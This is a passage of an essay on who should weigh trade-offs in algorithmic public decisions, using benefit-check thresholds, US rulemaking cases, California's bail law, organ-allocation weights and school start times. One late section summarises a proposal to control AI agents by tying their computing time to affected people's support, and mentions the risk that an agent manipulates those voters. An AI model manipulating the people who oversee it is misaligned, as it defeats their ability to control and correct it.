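Whatever method the official uses, de Fine Licht and Folland want the final decision to include the reasons for it, measures to reduce the harms she has accepted, and arrangements for monitoring and review. All three fit on a page. Suppose the hiring freeze has cut the benefits office's capacity from 3,500 full checks a month to 1,750. The director's record, with invented figures, might read as follows.

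*Subject: which claims to check during the hiring freeze*

| Option | Errors found per month | Errors paid per month | Correct claims checked per month | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Keep the threshold at 0.2 and let the queue grow | 1,050 | 900 | 700 | People with flagged claims, who wait three months for a check by February |
| B. Raise the threshold to 0.6 | 1,400 | 1,600 | 350 | Taxpayers, and claimants who must later repay money |
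| C. Keep the threshold and halve the time for each check | 1,400 | 1,600 | 1,400 | The same people as under B, and 1,050 more people with correct claims |
| D. Keep the threshold and borrow 25 caseworkers from appeals | 2,100 | 900 | 1,400 | People appealing against a refusal, whose wait rises from six weeks to ten |

- Choice: option B, from 2 November 2026.
- Reasons: C finds no more errors than B and burdens more people. A would leave 5,250 people waiting by February, 2,100 of them with correct claims, and some would fall behind on their rent. D finds 700 more errors a month than B, but people who are appealing have often had no income for weeks.
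- Weights: the office treats a missed error as four times as bad as a needless check. By that measure, D's extra errors found are worth 2,800 needless checks and its extra needless checks cost 1,050. In choosing B, the director judges that a shorter wait for appeals is worth at least the difference, 1,750 needless checks a month.
- Equity: the measure is the share of correct claims that staff check. Under B it is 8.3 per cent for irregular earners and 2.5 per cent for steady earners, compared with 31 and 12 per cent before the freeze. The gap shrinks, but irregular earners become 3.3 times as likely to face a needless check, up from a little over two and a half times.
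- Disagreement: the equality adviser preferred D, because under B more irregular earners will receive overpayments and end up in debt.
- Monitoring: internal auditors check 300 random unflagged claims a month. They should find about 58 errors.
- Review date: 29 January 2027, or at once if the auditors find more than 75 errors in a month, the supplier updates the model, or the freeze ends.
- Signed: the director of claims, by name.

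The entry on weights is probably the most useful part of the record, because critics can see exactly what to dispute. Someone who thinks four extra weeks for appellants are less harmful than their recorded weight implies can say so, and a court reviewing the decision has reasons to examine. Someone still had to choose the four options and which harms to count, and whether analysts can do that neutrally is a separate problem.

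### Signatures without decisions

The most common objection is that busy officials approve whatever they are given. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts this for a superior with too little time to study the options. If the director receives a 60-page assessment with one recommended option, the team that wrote it has set the threshold. Her signature may even do harm, because everyone else will assume that a senior person has thought about the decision.

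Defenders can reply that the paperwork is badly designed. A director can sign a risk assessment without noticing a trade-off in it, but the trade-off is harder to miss in a table showing 1,600 errors paid under one option and 900 under another. Outside review also helps. Canada's 2023 text required departments to consult at least one qualified expert for systems at levels II and III and at least two at level IV, and to publish the review or a summary. The 2024 draft extended that review to the impact assessment. It would also require the senior official to send the Treasury Board's staff a summary of how the system is fair and effective before it goes into use.

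These arrangements are sensible, but they show only that an official had the chance to decide. A department could publish how often its officials reject or change what their staff recommend, which would be good evidence of whether they actually decide. If its directors approved 40 systems and changed none, either the proposals were excellent or the directors were not reading them, and a few interviews would probably establish which.

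Time is also a constraint. De Fine Licht and Folland accept that small agencies may lack the staff to complete all five steps, and suggest concentrating on high-risk systems. That is reasonable if agencies classify their systems honestly. But if a high-risk label means more work and a more senior signature, every project team has a reason to argue for a lower one.

### Officials who prefer speed and savings

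A director who studies every option may still choose badly, because some objectives affect her own career more than others. Her minister sees waiting times and spending every month, but a claimant who waits three weeks for a needless check may not know that a model flagged her. The minister who defended AI in asylum decisions cited the time it saved, which was the figure available to the department.

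De Fine Licht and Folland recognise that ethical recommendations can conflict with political priorities. They suggest presenting such recommendations as serving long-term public value and building consensus around them. That may persuade a sympathetic minister, but an official who needs to cut costs before the next budget has little reason to listen.

Moving the decision higher up doesn't necessarily help. Canada sends its riskiest systems to the Treasury Board, which also controls government spending. Its ministers answer to Parliament and may worry more about a scandal than a director would, but they may be just as interested in savings.

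A better safeguard is to have someone else measure what the director might prefer to ignore. Internal auditors, rather than her own staff, count the errors among unflagged claims for the decision record, which also includes the equality adviser's disagreement. The director can still choose the cheapest option, but the record must show how many people it harms alongside her choice. Caseworkers and suppliers also have preferences, but they rarely have to record them.

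Even so, the official's record can only be as good as the facts her department collects. IRS leaders had authority over audit selection for years before outside researchers showed them its racial disparity.

The remaining objection is to the director's right to choose, even if she is careful and well informed. She decided that four weeks of an appellant's time outweighed 700 undetected errors a month. She is unelected, and the law that created the benefit may not address appellants' time or undetected errors. The dispute between DWP and Big Brother Watch over the advances model raises the same difficulty. Requiring an official to sign such a judgement shows who made it, but doesn't justify putting that person's values ahead of those of the people who disagree.

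## The view that legislatures and formal rulemaking should decide

The director's choice would be easier to defend if elected legislators had made it, or if the office had published it as a draft rule and answered objections before adopting it. Supporters of the third view want the legislature to write the balance between objectives into a statute, or to leave the details to an agency that must go through rulemaking. Much of the detailed argument comes from the United States, where litigation over rulemaking goes back decades.

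### Equipment or policy

If an office told its caseworkers to check every claim with more than a one-in-five chance of error, that instruction would plainly be policy. Software that applies the same threshold has the same effect on claimants, but an office that buys it will probably treat it as equipment, which is subject to different law. Mulligan and Bamberger think this is how important policy choices get made without the procedures that policy requires.

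Purchasing rules exist mainly to secure a good price and fair competition between bidders. Usually only a losing bidder can challenge a purchase, so a claimant can't challenge the purchase of software that delays their payment. The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires American federal agencies to give notice and take public comment before they make binding rules, but it exempts rules about agency management, contracts and benefits. A federal benefits office could therefore invoke the exemption twice, once for the software contract and once for the benefit.

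Agencies don't have to use this exemption. In 1969 ACUS, the federal body that advises on procedure, recommended abolishing it for benefits and contracts. The Department of Agriculture voluntarily gave notice and took comments on such matters for 42 years, until 2013. In 2010 the Taxpayer Advocate, a watchdog inside the IRS, called unsuccessfully for policies embedded in the agency's software to get the same vetting as written instructions.

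### Which choices need reasons

Mulligan and Bamberger would not require public consultation on systems that mainly support an agency's internal work, such as IT security. They take two tests from older court decisions about formulas and numerical limits to identify which design choices an agency needs to justify publicly.

One test is whether the choice restricts what the agency can decide later. In *Pickus v. United States Board of Parole* (1974), the board had issued a table without consulting anyone. The table set the range of months a prisoner should serve, based on the severity of the offence and a score that staff calculated from fixed criteria. The board called this a general statement of policy. The court held that the public should have had a chance to comment, because calculating the score was purely mechanical and the table left only a narrow range of months. In 1987 the same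 court reached a similar conclusion about federal limits on contaminants in food. The Food and Drug Administration said the limits merely indicated when it planned to enforce the law, but the court found that such precise numbers bound the agency in practice.

The other test is whether the choice involves a value judgement that neither the statute nor science dictates. A regulation on dangerous animals required "appropriate" fences, and an internal Department of Agriculture memo set the height at eight feet. In *Hoctor v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (1996), Judge Richard Posner rejected the memo. He reasoned that the more specific a number is, the harder it is to claim that the law already contained it. A threshold of 0.2 has the same problem if the statute only tells the office to pay people promptly and correctly.

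American courts can set aside agency decisions that are arbitrary or capricious. An agency must have examined the relevant data and shown a rational connection between the facts and its choice. In 1990 a court applied this standard to the mine safety regulator, which had considered whether carbon monoxide monitors would miss dangers but had ignored false alarms. The court sent the decision back for better reasoning. An office that accepted its supplier's threshold without comparing missed errors with needless checks would be in a similar position.

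Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to give reasons for what the system optimises, which data it uses, what the model assumes, and how staff work with it. They don't demand full rulemaking for every setting, since an agency can give reasons through other procedures.

Courts would still have to accept the comparison between a parole table and a risk score. The table largely determined how long someone stayed in prison, whereas the benefits office's threshold only determines whose claim a caseworker checks. American agencies also have wide freedom to decide whom to investigate. However, courts have reviewed general policies that separate the cases an agency will pursue from those it won't, as a threshold does.

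### Software that staff must use

Software can work as a rule even if it makes no predictions. In *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, Talbert (2026) describes eCAT, a program that American examiners must use when they first decide a disability claim. It takes them through a series of screens and produces the official explanation that judges later read.

The Social Security Administration once reconfigured eCAT so that examiners could no longer use a particular rule to decide a claim. The change was meant to stop them from using the rule by mistake and may have been sensible, but the agency made it in the software without changing the regulation. If the software leaves out a legally valid line of reasoning, the explanation of the decision will leave it out too, and a judge will have no reason to ask why.

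The effect was more obvious at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which decides whether to detain people while their immigration cases proceed. ICE removed "release" from the recommendations its risk assessment tool could make. Talbert cites a study estimating that this halved the number of releases.

Talbert thinks software may need rulemaking when three conditions hold: staff are required to use it for decisions about benefits, liberty or other protected interests; it restricts legally permissible reasoning across many cases; and its output becomes part of the record that courts review. He excludes minor threshold adjustments that barely affect results.

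Larger adjustments are harder to classify. If the benefits office raises its threshold from 0.2 to 0.6, it will miss 700 more errors a month, but caseworkers can reason about each flagged claim as before. The change would seem not to meet Talbert's second condition, although he also says agencies should consider notice and comment for changes that significantly affect outcomes. Mulligan and Bamberger's tests fit this case better because they apply directly to numbers that reflect a value judgement.

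### Settings that people can see

Mulligan and Bamberger also propose "contestable design", meaning software that shows users which settings involve value judgments and lets them question the results. Agencies would have to choose these settings during setup instead of accepting defaults. HunchLab, a crime-prediction program, let each community decide how much more important it was to prevent a murder than a burglary.

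Simulations could make such choices clear to the public. A visitor to the benefits office's website could move the threshold from 0.2 to 0.6 and see needless checks fall from 1,400 to 350 a month and missed errors rise from 900 to 1,600. Such a simulation would probably attract more useful comments than a technical description of the model.

One part of Mulligan and Bamberger's proposal, letting frontline staff easily change important thresholds, fits badly with public rulemaking. If a caseworker can raise the threshold on a busy day, a rule that took months of consultation no longer determines who gets checked. It would be better to show everyone the setting and let only the official authorised by the rule change it.

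Agencies would also need technical experts who don't work for the supplier. Mulligan and Bamberger looked to two central government teams for this expertise, the US Digital Service and 18F. In 2025 the Trump administration turned the US Digital Service into the US DOGE Service, the home of its cost-cutting programme, and closed 18F.

### California's bail law

A legislature that passes a law about an algorithm may still leave the hardest choices to others. In August 2018 California passed SB 10, which would have abolished money bail, the payment that lets people out of jail before trial. Courts would instead have relied partly on a risk assessment algorithm to decide whom to release.

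The law divided responsibility between the state and its counties. The Judicial Council, which makes rules for California's courts, would keep a list of approved tools and set standards for testing and using them. Each county's court would choose a tool from the list and could adopt its own rule on releasing people at medium risk. The law described low, medium and high risk as minimal, moderate and significant levels of risk but gave no numbers.

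Solow-Niederman, Choi and Van den Broeck (2019), in *The Institutional Life of Algorithmic Risk Assessment*, examine the tension between a tool that is fair and accurate across the state and one that suits local conditions. They explore three technical problems: proxies, Simpson's paradox and thresholds. The examples that follow are invented.

A home address might reveal little about a person's race in one county but a lot in a more segregated one. If the state tests a tool only on statewide data, it may approve the use of addresses without noticing that they act as a proxy, or stand-in, for race in some places.

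Simpson's paradox occurs when a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose the state wants to know how often a tool wrongly rates people as high risk. The table covers only people who would return to court and commit no crime if released.

| Area | Group A wrongly rated high risk | Group B wrongly rated high risk |
|---|---|---|
| City county | 240 of 800 (30%) | 70 of 200 (35%) |
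| Rural county | 20 of 200 (10%) | 120 of 800 (15%) |
| Both counties | 260 of 1,000 (26%) | 190 of 1,000 (19%) |

In each county, the tool makes this mistake more often for group B. With the counties combined, it makes the mistake more often for group A, because most of group A lives in the city, where the tool rates more people as high risk. A state official who saw only the bottom row might tell courts to rate fewer people in group A as high risk, which would widen the gap in both counties. A local judge who saw only one county would miss the heavier total burden on group A. A statute that only requires an unbiased tool leaves open which of these gaps matters.

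Thresholds raise a similar problem. Suppose 400 of every 1,000 people arrested in the city score above 0.3, compared with 100 of every 1,000 in the rural county. A statewide threshold of 0.3 treats people with the same score the same way, but it labels four times the share of people high risk in the city as in the rural county. If each county instead labels its highest-scoring 200 of every 1,000 people high risk, counties can plan around their jails and staff, but someone who scores just above 0.3 will be high risk in the rural county and not in the city.

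The Columbia Law Review article *Privatizing Sentencing* argues that legislators must strengthen statutes on predicting reoffending, because current statutes let private actors use government power with little public oversight. A stronger version of SB 10 could have specified who sets the thresholds, whether courts should measure fairness by county or statewide, and how many people they may needlessly detain.

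SB 10 never took effect. Opponents forced a referendum, which put the law on hold (We Robot, 2019), and in November 2020 about 56 per cent of voters rejected it. The bail industry had campaigned against the law to protect its business, while some civil rights groups objected to the algorithm. Voters could only accept or reject the whole law, so the result gives little indication of which thresholds or measures of fairness they would have wanted.

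### Values laundering and audited systems

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, is more optimistic about AI in government but agrees that it shouldn't settle political questions. He separates routine decisions, such as whether a person qualifies for a benefit, from technical rules and from trade-offs on which people can disagree even when they accept the same facts. An agency that lets an AI system resolve such a trade-off risks "values laundering", or hiding a political choice behind technology that looks neutral.

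These categories can overlap. In the benefits office, each claim is a routine decision, but the threshold applied to all claims is a value-laden trade-off. Caputo's remedy would cover the threshold, because he wants agencies to record how they set the weights and which error rates they tolerate.

That record would accompany a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system that an agency relies on in making rules or deciding cases. The dossier would cover the system's purpose, data, test results, known weaknesses, monitoring and changes. It would also name the official responsible, list any limits the supplier puts on disclosure, and record whether staff use their power to disagree with the system in practice. High-stakes systems would need more detail. The dossier would be part of the official record, so a claimant's lawyer could argue in court that the agency had tested the model badly or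 ignored a known fault.

Judges can't easily tell whether a model is good, so Caputo proposes "deference to audit". If an agency has completed the dossier, tested and monitored the system, and had independent auditors verify the work, the court would presume the technical parts of its decision were reasonable. Challengers could still win by proving a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests missed.

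This would give agencies a good reason to test their systems. An auditor can confirm that the benefits model catches 70 per cent of errors and that 60 per cent of its flags are right, but she can't establish that 1,400 needless checks a month are acceptable. Caputo limits the presumption to technical matters, but a threshold is both a technical setting and a value judgement. A busy judge might treat a clean audit as approval of both unless the agency has to defend its weights separately.

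### Three years to change one number

The most practical objection is that rulemaking is slow. Caputo reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency took three years to change one number, its limit on fine particles in the air. The agency processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page introduction to the rule. If the benefits office needed that long to respond to its hiring freeze, it would not have a new threshold until late 2029.

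A rule could instead fix the things that should change slowly and let the director adjust the rest. It might count a missed error as much as four needless checks, and require that, among people with correct claims, no group be checked at more than twice the rate of another. The director could then move the threshold within those limits. She could not choose option B without a formal exemption, because under it irregular earners are 3.3 times as likely as steady earners to face a needless check.

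Caputo recognises that his dossier could become another layer of procedure. He expects agencies to reuse audits across many decisions, so that the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the complexity of the systems. Agencies would have to test this prediction, and he says his proposal fails if costs grow just as fast.

### Whether publication helps cheats

Agencies also worry that people will exploit published rules. Some have refused public-records requests about their algorithms for this reason. The risk depends on what agencies publish. A claimant who knows that the threshold is 0.2 learns little, because she can't calculate her own score. But if the office announced that it never checks claims below a certain amount, dishonest claimants could keep their claims below that amount.

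The office can therefore publish the weights, the error rates and the results for each group while keeping the detailed warning signs confidential. Independent auditors can inspect those signs, and courts can examine them under a confidentiality order. Some responses to publication are also welcome, since more people will attach their payslips if they learn that missing ones lead to checks.

Random checks add protection because no one can avoid them by studying the model. Under the director's decision record, auditors examine 300 unflagged claims a month and expect to find about 58 errors. If cheats got another 500 errors past the model while staff still checked 1,750 claims, auditors would expect to find about 76, just above the 75 that triggers a review. They might therefore need a few months to be sure.

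### Legislators who would rather not choose

Making legislators decide is harder. Caputo observes that Congress may lack the expertise, be deadlocked, or fail to foresee the question when it passes a law. Some members may also prefer to leave an unpopular choice to an agency and then blame the agency. A bill that promises quick, accurate and fair payments will attract more votes than one that specifies how many honest claimants the office may delay.

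American courts have put some pressure on Congress to be clearer through the "major questions" doctrine, which requires agencies to have clear authorisation from Congress for major policy choices. But a benefits threshold is unlikely to count as a major policy choice, and judges can't force a deadlocked legislature to act. Caputo suggests that AI tools could at least show legislators which assumptions an agency's conclusion depends on, and how the conclusion would change under different assumptions.

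Legislators sometimes set an explicit tolerance for errors. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a federal budget law of July 2025, did so for food stamps, which states administer with federal money. As enacted, it makes states with too many payment errors pay part of the benefit costs from the 2028 fiscal year. A state with an error rate below 6 per cent pays nothing. Other states pay 5 per cent of benefit costs for error rates from 6 to just under 8 per cent, 10 per cent for rates from 8 to just under 10 per cent, and 15 per cent for rates of 10 per cent or more. For a state that distributes $2 billion a year, an increase in the error rate from 7.9 to 8.1 per cent would cost another $100 million.

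Congress made this choice openly, and voters can hold its members responsible. But the error rate counts only payments that are too high or too low. A separate measure counts people whom a state wrongly refuses, and it doesn't affect the state's bill. A state can therefore save money by demanding more paperwork, even if some eligible families give up. A court could tell an agency to reconsider a rule that ignored one kind of error, as one did with the mine safety regulator. But Congress doesn't have to give reasons for a statute, so the families would have to persuade it to change the law.

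## The view that the people affected should set the weights

Congress's food-stamp law charges states for wrong payments but not for wrongly refusing benefits. Families who lost food stamps through a caseworker's mistake would probably have written the law differently. Supporters of the fourth view want people like them to set the weights, or at least to have a large say.

The best argument for this view is that nobody is an expert on how bad a needless check is compared with a missed error. A statistician can estimate how many of each a threshold will produce, but comparing them is a judgement about people's lives, and the people affected have the best claim to make it.

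Claimants also know things that the office doesn't. The director decided that four more weeks of waiting for an appeal mattered more than 700 undetected errors a month, but she has probably never spent ten weeks without an income. Claimants who have could tell her what it was like. They could also correct assumptions she might hold, such as that claimants always want fewer checks. Someone who has spent two years repaying an overpayment may prefer a short delay to another debt.

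It is less obvious who counts as affected. Taxpayers pay for missed errors. A claimant who is lying about her rent is also affected by the checks, and would benefit from fewer of them. The office could invite several groups, but it would then have to set a weight for each group's answers.

### From comparisons to weights

Most people can say which of two results they care about more, and roughly by how much, though few could say offhand that finding errors deserves 54 per cent of the weight. The analytic hierarchy process, a method Thomas Saaty set out in 1980, requires only these comparisons. Participants compare two results at a time on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important), and a short calculation turns their answers into weights.

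Suppose the benefits office uses it to choose between two of the director's options for the hiring freeze. Option B raised the threshold, and option D borrowed caseworkers from appeals. D finds 700 more errors a month than B, but it also checks 1,050 more correct claims and makes the wait for an appeal four weeks longer.

A claimant who once had to repay a large overpayment rates finding more errors as twice as important as shortening appeals and three times as important as reducing needless checks. She rates shortening appeals as twice as important as reducing needless checks. Each row of the table shows how important she considers one result compared with the others.

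| | Errors found | Shorter appeals | Fewer needless checks | Cube root of the row's product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.82 | 54% |
| Shorter appeals | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 30% |
| Fewer needless checks | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.55 | 16% |

The office multiplies the three numbers in each row, takes the cube root, and divides it by the sum of the three cube roots, 3.37. The claimant said that errors count twice as much as appeals, and appeals twice as much as needless checks. That implies errors should count four times as much as needless checks, but she said three. The calculation smooths out small inconsistencies like this one.

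Under the claimant's weights, option D beats option B by 54 to 46, because D is better on errors found and B is better on the other two criteria. By those weights, the director chose wrongly. But if she had answered 2 instead of 3 in a single comparison, errors found would have received a weight of 49 per cent and B would have won.

Suppose a second claimant, who is waiting for an appeal, gives shorter appeals 54 per cent of the weight, fewer needless checks 30 and errors found 16. The average of the two claimants' weights is 42 for appeals, 23 for needless checks and 35 for errors. This average looks like the view of someone with mild preferences, although both claimants feel strongly and disagree.

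### Points for lungs

American transplant officials have used this method to help decide who gets a donated organ. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the allocation rules, and the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), a federal agency, oversees it. The old rules sorted patients into classes with hard boundaries, such as whether a patient was inside or outside a circle around the donor hospital. The OPTN wanted to replace the classes with a points system called continuous distribution. Each patient gets a rating from 0 to 1 on each attribute, such as urgency, and the total score is

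score = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ

where *r* is the rating on an attribute and *w* its weight.

In 2020 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) invited anyone with an interest in transplants to compare six attributes of lung patients, two attributes at a time. Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, reports that 196 people took part and spent an average of eight minutes each. Professionals from transplant hospitals made up 44 per cent of participants and patients 31 per cent, which is higher than patients' usual share of those who comment on OPTN proposals.

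The network also hired a research firm to work out which weights the old rules implied, much as an outsider can infer the benefits office's view of errors from its threshold. Nearness to the donor had a weight of 81 per cent, but that figure comes from comparing a patient at the donor hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. With more realistic distances, its weight was far lower, though still the largest of any attribute. *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* describes the main use of such figures as a comparison with the weights people think the attributes should have.

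The OPTN's lung committee then compared the community's answers with its own and prepared to repeat the exercise (OPTN, 2020). The table shows the committee's final answers, taken from a slide presentation (OPTN, 2021), alongside the weights that eventually became policy.

| Attribute | Implied by old rules | Community, 2020 | Committee's final answers | Points policy, from 2023 | Since May 2026 |
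|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7% | 18% | 29% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Survival after transplant | 3% | 19% | 13% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Age | 4% | 22% | 31% | 20% | 18.9% |
| Hard-to-match biology | 5% | 18% | 17% | 15% | 14.2% |
| Past living donor | none | 11% | 4% | 5% | 4.7% |
| Nearness and ease of placement | 81% | 10% | 6% | 10% | 15% |

The community column gives six groups of participants equal influence. The points policy's weight for age favours children, whereas the old rules for adult donors' lungs favoured adults.

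The participants seem to have had some influence. The old lung score gave urgency twice the weight of survival after a transplant, and the committee roughly kept that ratio in its answers. The community weighted the two about equally, as did the final policy. But the committee had also asked for computer modelling of several sets of weights, so the community's answers may not have been the reason for the change.

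The exercise also measured how people weigh equity against efficiency. Alcorn sorted the attributes into those that serve equity and those that serve utility, meaning the total good the organs do. Every group of participants split its weight almost evenly between the two, and the general public had the widest gap, at 10 percentage points. Ease of placement, the attribute closest to administrative efficiency, ranked last overall.

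The groups differed more on narrower questions. When asked to weigh only urgency and survival, the general public gave survival 64 per cent of the weight, while hospital professionals gave it 44 per cent. Staff of the organisations that recover donor organs ranked past living donors first, whereas every other group ranked them last or second to last.

Alcorn later wrote that, in initial modelling, the new policies cut deaths on the waiting list by more than a third and also placed organs more efficiently. This forecast suggests that the old rules could have been improved considerably on both goals without sacrificing either.

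### The board changes the weights

In October 2025 HRSA's preliminary analyses linked the points policy to a rise in lungs going to patients out of sequence. If hospitals and organ recovery organisations skip people on the list, the weights no longer determine who gets the lungs, so HRSA had a reason to act. On 20 November the OPTN's board voted to raise the weight on ease of placement from 10 to 15 per cent and cut the other weights in proportion. In its *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, HRSA expects shorter journeys and better compliance but acknowledges that the change won't end the problem.

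A shift of five points can change who is first in line. Suppose a patient far from the donor has 42 points for everything except placement and 3 for placement, while a nearby patient has 36 and 8. The distant patient leads by 45 to 44. With the new weights, and the same ratings, the nearby patient leads by 46 to 44.2. (The board also replaced the scale for rating distance, which this example ignores.)

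The lung committee had unanimously opposed the change. In a letter supported by 17 other patient groups, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) complained that the decision was made without engaging patients. It argued that lung patients being skipped was a problem that had largely resolved itself, and that the committee had seen modelling in which the change increased deaths on the waiting list, particularly among people who are hard to match. The foundation also reports that an international society of heart and lung transplant specialists criticised the evidence and worried about patients with blood type O.

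The board had used an emergency procedure, which let it take public comment afterwards. The policy had to go out for comment within six months (OPTN 2026). The new weights took effect on 7 May 2026, according to a comment on HRSA's website. The comment period ran until 3 July, so patients were objecting to a rule that already applied to them.

### Kidneys

The kidney exercise had more participants, but a smaller share of them were patients. Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys*, counts 431, of whom 65 per cent were transplant hospital professionals and 10 per cent were patients. A parallel exercise for pancreases had 390 participants, according to OPTN (2022).

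This time the organisers presented the attributes as descriptions of patients. Participants chose, for example, between someone who could no longer have dialysis and someone who had waited 10 to 15 years. The patient who could no longer have dialysis ranked first overall, and the patient who lived near the donor ranked last. In comments questioning the choices on offer, one participant proposed an exception process for patients who could no longer have dialysis, and another thought that hospitals could too easily game a rule that rewards urgency.

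Turning the answers into policy took years. OPTN (2023) describes the kidney committee working with MIT researchers to adjust the policy, with attention to hard-to-match patients, children and travel distances. In *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Update, Summer 2024*, Temple (2024) sets out re-optimised weights and spends some 33 pages on efficiency.

HRSA then paused the project because, according to its *Modernization in Action*, the network must deal with out-of-sequence allocation before it develops new policies of this kind. In July 2025 staff told the kidney committee that the pause would last until further notice, and one member expressed disappointment (OPTN, 2025). The committee's OPTN minutes from November list the project as paused, with no date for resuming it. More than three years after the exercise, its answers had not yet been used to allocate kidneys.

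### Boston's school timetable

In 1990, Boston set its school start times in three tiers, at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, which let one bus serve up to three schools each morning. The schools were supposed to swap tiers every five years, but the city never enforced this. By 2017, 74 per cent of high school students started before 8:00, which is bad for teenagers' sleep and health. Younger children in richer neighbourhoods tended to start later, and poor teenagers were more likely than others to start very early.

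Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) first addressed bus routing in *From School Buses to Start Times*. Their program drew up several possible sets of routes for each school, then picked the combination that let the most buses move on to another school. Its routes needed 530 buses, compared with 650 for the city's handmade routes. The district cautiously removed 50 buses in the first year and saved almost $5 million, while the average ride stayed at about 23 minutes.

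Start times were harder because people wanted different things. From 2016 the district consulted the public about broad values, and four objectives emerged: fewer high school students starting before 8:00, fewer younger children finishing after 4:00, priority for schools with many special education students, and money saved on buses for classrooms. The district also wanted to achieve these equitably. The researchers gave each objective *k* a weight *w* and looked for the timetable with the lowest total cost:

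total cost = Σₖ *w*ₖ × (Σ *c*ₖ(school, time) + Σ *c*ₖ(school, time; other school, other time))

The first term inside the brackets measures how bad a start time is for one school. The second measures how badly two schools' times fit together, for instance because one bus can't serve both. The program takes a timetable, picks some schools at random, finds the best times for them while keeping the rest fixed, and repeats until it finds no further improvement.

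The researchers explored tens of thousands of trade-offs for the district. The proposed timetable would have cut the share of high school students starting before 8:00 from 74 to 6 per cent, and the share of younger children finishing after 4:00 from 33 to 15 per cent. It would also have freed as much as $18 million for classrooms. In December 2017 the Boston School Committee unanimously approved a policy that start times should optimise the agreed objectives.

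Parents, community groups and city councillors protested, and the district shelved the plan two weeks after the vote, according to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now works. Bertsimas and colleagues had described this more hopefully as a delay to adjust the weights.

*Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) attributes the failure to people feeling excluded despite a public consultation. The consultation had asked about values, and parents can agree that teenagers need sleep without agreeing that their own six-year-old should start school an hour earlier. They learned about the earlier start only when the timetable came out.

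A separate survey had asked families and staff which start times they preferred. They leaned towards 8:00 to 8:30 but disagreed widely, even within one school. Meeting individual preferences was also expensive, since each extra point on the survey's satisfaction score could require dozens more buses. Schools with more disadvantaged students had lower response rates, so the survey underrepresented their families. Teenagers in those families often had the worst start times, which stayed in place when the plan was shelved.

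### San Francisco's spreadsheet

In December 2020 San Francisco's school district asked Delarue for help with 133 schools and more than 50,000 students. He worked with Martin again and with Zhen Lian of Yale. A new California law required high schools to start no earlier than 8:30 and middle schools no earlier than 8:00. The district's schools had as many as 18 different start times.

In Boston, each timetable had taken about 30 minutes to compute. In San Francisco, the researchers used a simpler estimate of bus costs, which cut this to tens of seconds. They narrowed the possibilities to a few thousand timetables that were good enough, which district staff could filter through a Google spreadsheet. Staff could tick a box, for instance to keep a school's start time within certain limits, and see the best timetables that remained.

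People looked at real timetables, rejected those they couldn't accept, and learned what they cared about as they went. This elicited their weights without asking them to state, for example, that sleep is three times as important as bus costs. The researchers concluded that districts should invest in better interactive tools before faster algorithms, because policymakers and analysts lose so much time waiting for each other.

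By April 2021 the district had settled on three start times: 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30. Many neighboring elementary schools would finish at the same time, so their teachers could train together. The timetable saved almost $5.5 million a year in bus costs. In a survey a year later, a majority of elementary school parents and staff appeared to approve of the changes.

INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) presents this as evidence that districts can adopt healthier schedules and cut costs. But San Francisco had advantages. Its schools were teaching online, so families had no current routine to defend, and its old timetable of 18 start times probably left a lot of room for savings. The later survey covered elementary schools, although the law was mainly about teenagers.

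The law also settled the most divisive question in advance. It barred high schools and middle schools from the 7:50 slot, so nobody in San Francisco had to defend putting teenagers' sleep ahead of younger children's mornings, whereas Boston's district had to make that choice itself.

It is also unclear how much parents decided. *Let's Have a Conversation* lists parents among the people who used the tools, along with principals, administrators and transport coordinators. UVA Darden mostly describes policymakers using them. If parents mainly saw the results, the San Francisco case is better evidence for giving officials good tools than for letting the people affected set the weights.

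### Permission to keep running

In these cases, officials had to carry out whatever participants wanted. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a more direct form of control for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. An agent would get computing time only while enough of the people it affects support it.

Each verified person would hold an amount of a special currency and could spend it on keeping the agent running or on stopping it. If the contributions on one side are *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, that side's support is

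*S* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)²

This rewards having many contributors. Five supporters who spend 4 each have support of 100, while a single objector who spends 36 has support of only 36, so the agent runs even though the objector spent more than the five supporters combined. Supporters need a larger lead to start the agent than to keep it running. Outside experts would cap its computing time however popular it was. The computer chips would require a signed licence that expires, so an agent that lost its support would stop.

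The proposal is a mathematical model, and Chandra and colleagues limit it to agents that have reversible effects and a definable community of affected people. They say the main unsolved problem is that an agent might manipulate the people who vote on it. Voters also decide only whether the agent runs, so claimants could shut down the benefits office's model but could not choose between a threshold of 0.2 and one of 0.3.

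### Who takes part

Professionals and organised groups can take part more easily than people in difficulty. Patients made up only a tenth of the participants in the kidney exercise, and most of this group were transplant recipients or their relatives, who had a strong interest in the subject but were no longer waiting for a kidney.

The OPTN responded by publishing a second set of results that gave each of the six groups equal influence. This stops the largest group from dominating but can give a few individuals a lot of power. The general public made up 1 per cent of participants in the kidney exercise, or about four people, so each of their answers counted roughly 65 times as much as a hospital professional's.

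Organised campaigns can also help people who would otherwise go unheard. Someone who struggles to breathe may need a foundation to follow the board's agenda for her. Several of the comments on the lung change repeated the same four paragraphs, and the Lung Transplant Foundation had given supporters sample messages for social media. Several commenters also added their own stories, which an official could overlook by dismissing the comments as a campaign.

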